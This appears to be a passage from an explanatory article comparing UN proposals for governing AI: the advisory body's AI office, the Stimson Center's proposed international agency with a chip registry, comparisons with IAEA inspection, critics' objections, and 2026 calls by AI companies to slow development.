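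Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and Hickok and colleagues expect his successor to continue the July initiatives. Ponzio and his co-authors warned in 2024 that governments agree on principles much more easily than on paying for them. They cited the $100 billion a year in climate finance that rich countries promised in 2009, which was slow to arrive partly because of unrealistic hopes for private money. The Frontier AI Collaborative would need the same donors as the fund, and it too appears to remain a proposal.

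## Why did Ponzio want an international agency and not just a UN office?

Ponzio and his co-authors doubted that a small office in the UN Secretariat would have the capacity or authority to coordinate the world's work on AI. They proposed an International AI Agency that would also monitor AI companies and keep a registry of advanced chips. The advisory body considered an agency but decided that nobody had yet made a good enough case for one.

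The idea of an international AI agency predates both plans. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Guterres soon supported them, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The advisory body's terms of reference therefore included the possible functions, form and timing of a new agency.

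### The AI office

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI described the office as the "glue" for its other proposals. The staff would report to the Secretary-General and advise him on AI, keep in touch with companies and civil society, and help UN agencies take a common position. They would also support the panel, the dialogue and the other new bodies. The advisory body expected this to cost less than giving each its own support team. Some staff would come on loan from agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO. The office would focus on civilian uses of AI.

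Its list of first-year tasks is long for a "light" office. Staff would recruit the panel's experts, design the global fund, publish a list of investment priorities and classify the risks that global governance must address. The fund was to pay for its first projects within six months of its creation. The policy dialogue's first priority would be risk thresholds and safety frameworks in different countries. The advisory body gave no budget or staff numbers, so Ponzio's doubts about capacity seem fair. His doubts about authority also seem fair, because staff could neither require a company to disclose anything nor check what it told them.

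The UN now has an office that does part of this work. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked Guterres to propose an office that would build on the existing office of his Envoy on Technology, which had hosted the advisory body. The Envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025. It coordinates the UN's digital work and helps put the Compact into practice. AI is only one of its subjects, and it has no power to regulate AI. It is also not the scientific panel's secretariat, so its role in AI is smaller than the advisory body had planned.

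### Why the advisory body stopped short of an agency

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gave two main reasons for not recommending an agency. Its consultations had not produced a convincing case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The members also wanted to make proposals that the UN could realistically achieve within a year. These are reasons for waiting, and the members did not reject an agency in principle.

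They named three developments that might change the calculation:

- Developers might be close to building AI systems that nobody could control or contain.
- Someone might deploy systems that investigators could not trace back to a person, a company or a state.
- AI systems might show signs of superintelligence, which the members did not see in the systems of 2024.

The members acknowledged that if governments wait for a threat to appear, their response might come too late because AI develops so fast. They suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question. But nobody would have the job of announcing that AI had crossed one of the three thresholds, and member states would still have to decide whether to act.

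Their main historical precedent developed slowly. Governments first limited chemical weapons in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, but agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 1993. The members also described quicker and looser models, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up without a treaty in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members review one another's compliance, and countries and companies that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations. A similar body for AI would be stronger than a UN office and easier to create than a nuclear-style agency, but neither the advisory body nor Ponzio's program worked out what it would look like.

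### The Stimson agency

In the Stimson Center report of September 2024, Ponzio and his co-authors gave the International AI Agency five functions:

1. Raise the profile of global AI regulation, capacity-building and wider access to AI, and help to fund them.
2. Provide "thought leadership" on AI agreements and initiatives at the General Assembly, the Security Council, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the G20.
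3. Monitor, evaluate and report on the AI industry's safeguards and on computing power, partly through a registry of AI chips.
4. Improve coordination among member states, the WTO, the G20 and regional bodies, so that AI contributes more to development.
5. Connect existing AI governance initiatives so that they can share good practice.

They also wanted the agency to help countries combat disinformation made with AI. The scientific panel would work under the agency, which would also oversee the Frontier AI Collaborative.

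The table compares this agency with the AI office and with the future agency that the advisory body sketched but did not recommend.

| | AI office | Stimson agency | Advisory body's possible future agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Yes, mainly across the UN | Yes, including the WTO, G20 and regional bodies | Yes, on emergencies, accountability and peaceful uses |
| Monitoring | No | Industry safeguards and computing power | AI systems that could threaten peace or human rights |
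| Investigating incidents | No | Not listed | Yes |
| Verifying compliance | No | Not listed | Yes, with international obligations |
| Safety standards | Supports the standards exchange | Not listed | Develops and promotes them |

Only the third of the Stimson functions clearly requires more than an office. A larger office could do much of the rest, which is advocacy, advice and coordination. The agency that the advisory body considered possible would resemble the IAEA more than Ponzio's would, since it would investigate incidents and verify compliance. Ponzio and the advisory body therefore disagreed more about when to create an agency than about how powerful it should eventually be.

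The wording also became milder over time. In June 2024, Ponzio and colleagues still wanted the agency to "improve oversight" of AI regulation worldwide. By September, the agency's first function had become "visibility, advocacy, and resource mobilization". They also wrote in the September report that the agency would govern and regulate AI, but did not say what it could do to a company or government that refused to cooperate. In the August 2025 op-ed for Inter Press Service, Ponzio and his co-authors kept the reports on industry safeguards but did not mention the chip registry.

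### Trade, standards and data

Ponzio and colleagues first introduced the registry in June 2024, when they widened the agency's mandate to include economic governance. They wanted the agency to track trade in AI services and the use of AI in managing trade, help apply WTO rules to goods that contain AI, and advise UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. They were concerned that national restrictions on moving data abroad would split the digital economy into separate markets.

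The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI addressed some of the same problems in two of its smaller proposals, the standards exchange and the data framework. The number of AI standards adopted by three groups of standards bodies had grown from three in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, but these bodies had not agreed on definitions of terms such as "fairness" and "safety". The exchange would maintain a register and bring the bodies together with companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel to debate and evaluate the standards.

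The data framework would cover AI training data. An existing body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law would start the process, which could produce model contracts instead of binding law. The advisory body also wanted to encourage data trusts, in which trustees control access to pooled data on terms its owners set. It was more worried than Ponzio's program about companies taking whatever data they could get, and about communities whose languages and cultures are missing from the data.

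Suppose a Kenyan company wants to sell credit-scoring software in Brazil. Through the exchange, it could learn which fairness tests exist and what each one measures. A model contract from the data framework could help it license Brazilian lending data. The Stimson agency would treat the case as a trade question and examine whether restrictions on moving data abroad were keeping foreign companies out.

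A small company might find one agency easier to deal with than several forums. But in the same June 2024 report, Ponzio and his co-authors urged the WTO and UNCTAD to separate their roles more clearly. An AI agency with a trade mandate would add a third institution with overlapping duties. The advisory body's plan would leave most of the work with organizations that already have the expertise.

### Could an agency inspect AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material?

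Under the IAEA, states accept safeguards against the use of nuclear material for weapons, and in return they get help with peaceful uses such as energy and medicine. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Inspectors check that these states comply, and the Security Council can act against a state that does not.

In the Stimson Center report, Ponzio and his co-authors admitted that AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Nuclear material gives off radiation, and inspectors can install sensors and cameras in the places that handle it. If someone blocks this equipment, the IAEA usually finds out. They wrote that AI has no "clear physical marker" and that even its developers may not understand why a system reaches a particular decision. They added that non-proliferation, the IAEA's work to stop the spread of weapons, involves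 "much more gray area and debate" for AI.

A chip registry would let the agency track new chips on their way to AI supercomputers. Ponzio and colleagues pointed out that production of the most advanced chips is highly concentrated, and that chips are easier to count than skilled people. Officials could use the registry to see who had enough computing power to train the most advanced models, which they now know mostly from what companies choose to disclose.

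If a company registered 100,000 chips at one data centre, the agency would know that someone there could train a very capable model, but not whether the company was designing medicines or software for cyberattacks, since the same chips can do both. To find out, inspectors would need access to the company's computers or records, but the five functions do not include inspections. Inspectors would also miss any chips that smugglers or uncooperative governments kept off the list. Unlike uranium, a trained model can be copied, and anyone who obtained a copy could run it elsewhere on far fewer chips than it took to train.

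The registry would therefore help most with the training of very large models, the part of AI that most resembles the nuclear industry. Ryan Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that AI has much lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology because data, algorithms and expertise are easier to obtain. That is true of most AI, but few organizations can afford the hardware for the largest models.

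A registry would do little about the grey area. Nuclear inspectors know what counts as a violation because governments have agreed on it. Nabil notes that China, Russia and the United States tend to agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, while experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. Governments would have to decide what nobody may build or do before an agency could report a breach. Ponzio wants a separate treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which would set those limits for one use of AI, but he and his co-authors did not propose that the agency verify compliance with it.

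CIRSD, an international affairs think tank, reports that the AI experts Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury joined Altman in supporting an agency like the IAEA, while several nuclear specialists argued against the idea.

### Objections to a central agency

Nabil directs technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington. His main objection applies to the Stimson plan, though he was not writing about it. He argues that one agency could not deal well with autonomous weapons, facial recognition and unequal access to AI, because they belong to arms control, human rights and development respectively. He would rather have each existing UN body work on AI in its own field. To show how hard it is to agree, he cites a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons from October 2023. Five countries voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China.

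The Stimson plan partly addresses this by dividing the work among the scientific panel, the agency and the Frontier AI Collaborative. The agency would also coordinate bodies such as the WTO without replacing them. But Nabil warns against an agency "without a specific mandate", and the mandate in the Stimson plan covers subjects as different as disinformation, trade law and the carbon footprint of computing. His criticism would apply less to an agency that only monitored the training of the largest models. Nabil accepts that some problems may eventually require new institutions.

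Kerry thought even the advisory body's modest proposals would put a UN "superstructure" on top of networks that were already working, and he objected to a standards exchange that would evaluate other bodies' standards. He accepted an AI office as long as it acted "as a facilitator rather than a policymaker". He cited the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as an example of a successful network. By May 2024, a group of 53 countries supported the code and a broader set of principles.

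Kerry's argument is stronger against an agency than against an office. But the G7 code is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it if complying is too costly. Ponzio's case for independent monitoring is strongest here, because a network of willing governments and companies can do little to influence those that refuse to cooperate.

The Carnegie Endowment paper of March 2024 is more of a forecast. It predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, because AI raises too many different problems and the major powers disagree too much for a single body. Like Kerry, the paper describes an advantage in letting small groups of countries move ahead, but it also notes that institutions may duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, that governments become harder to hold to account, and that dissatisfied countries can turn to whichever forum suits them best.

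Ponzio and his co-authors largely agree with the Carnegie Endowment on what is wrong with fragmented governance. The paper proposes that countries negotiate shared principles early. An agency might do more to hold them to those principles, but the countries that benefit from shopping around would have to agree to create it.

In his October 2024 interview with Correio Sabiá, Ponzio himself also raised the fear that a multilateral institution with too strong a mandate "could stifle innovation and progress". He replied that AI has immense potential if people monitor and use it well, and that nobody could stop certain countries and corporations from developing it anyway. He compared AI to globalization, which he thought governments should manage better instead of trying to avoid.

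The reply suggests that Ponzio wanted to watch and steer AI development more than to stop it, which is reassuring about the agency's aims. It is less informative about costs. Companies would have to prepare reports for the agency, which might be harder for small developers than for large ones. In the Stimson Center report, he and his co-authors expected some companies to oppose their reforms for fear of higher costs and lower profits. The reply also makes the agency look weaker, because if governments cannot prevent dangerous development, an agency could do little more than warn about it.

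### Have the calls to slow AI revived the idea?

Part of the industry has since changed its position. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). On 23 September the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to help regulate the technology, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026).

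The nuclear comparison returned at the same time. A candidate to succeed Guterres wanted AI to be regulated in a similar way to nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A day later, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organization that inspects chemical weapons sites, argued in their op-ed *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world had governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

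These appeals have revived the debate, but no government is known to have formally proposed an agency at the General Assembly. Anthony Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. In October, Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that a counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control.

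Oweke, the former UN negotiator, told Stokel-Walker that the companies' appeals would probably not change much at the UN in the short run. Governments have already settled on their institutions, and the next chance to review the panel and the dialogue comes in 2027 or 2028, though governments could introduce a new resolution before then. Oweke also complained that the companies had asked governments to act together but had barely taken part in the UN's discussions of AI.

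Governments could also start with a single function. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested to Stokel-Walker that they might agree on a shared system for detecting and reporting AI incidents, so that each country wouldn't have to build one. The advisory body had included incident reports among the tasks of a possible agency, and this task would not require a chip registry or a new treaty. Oweke said that for the UN to do more than host discussions, someone would have to convince the US government and its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task".
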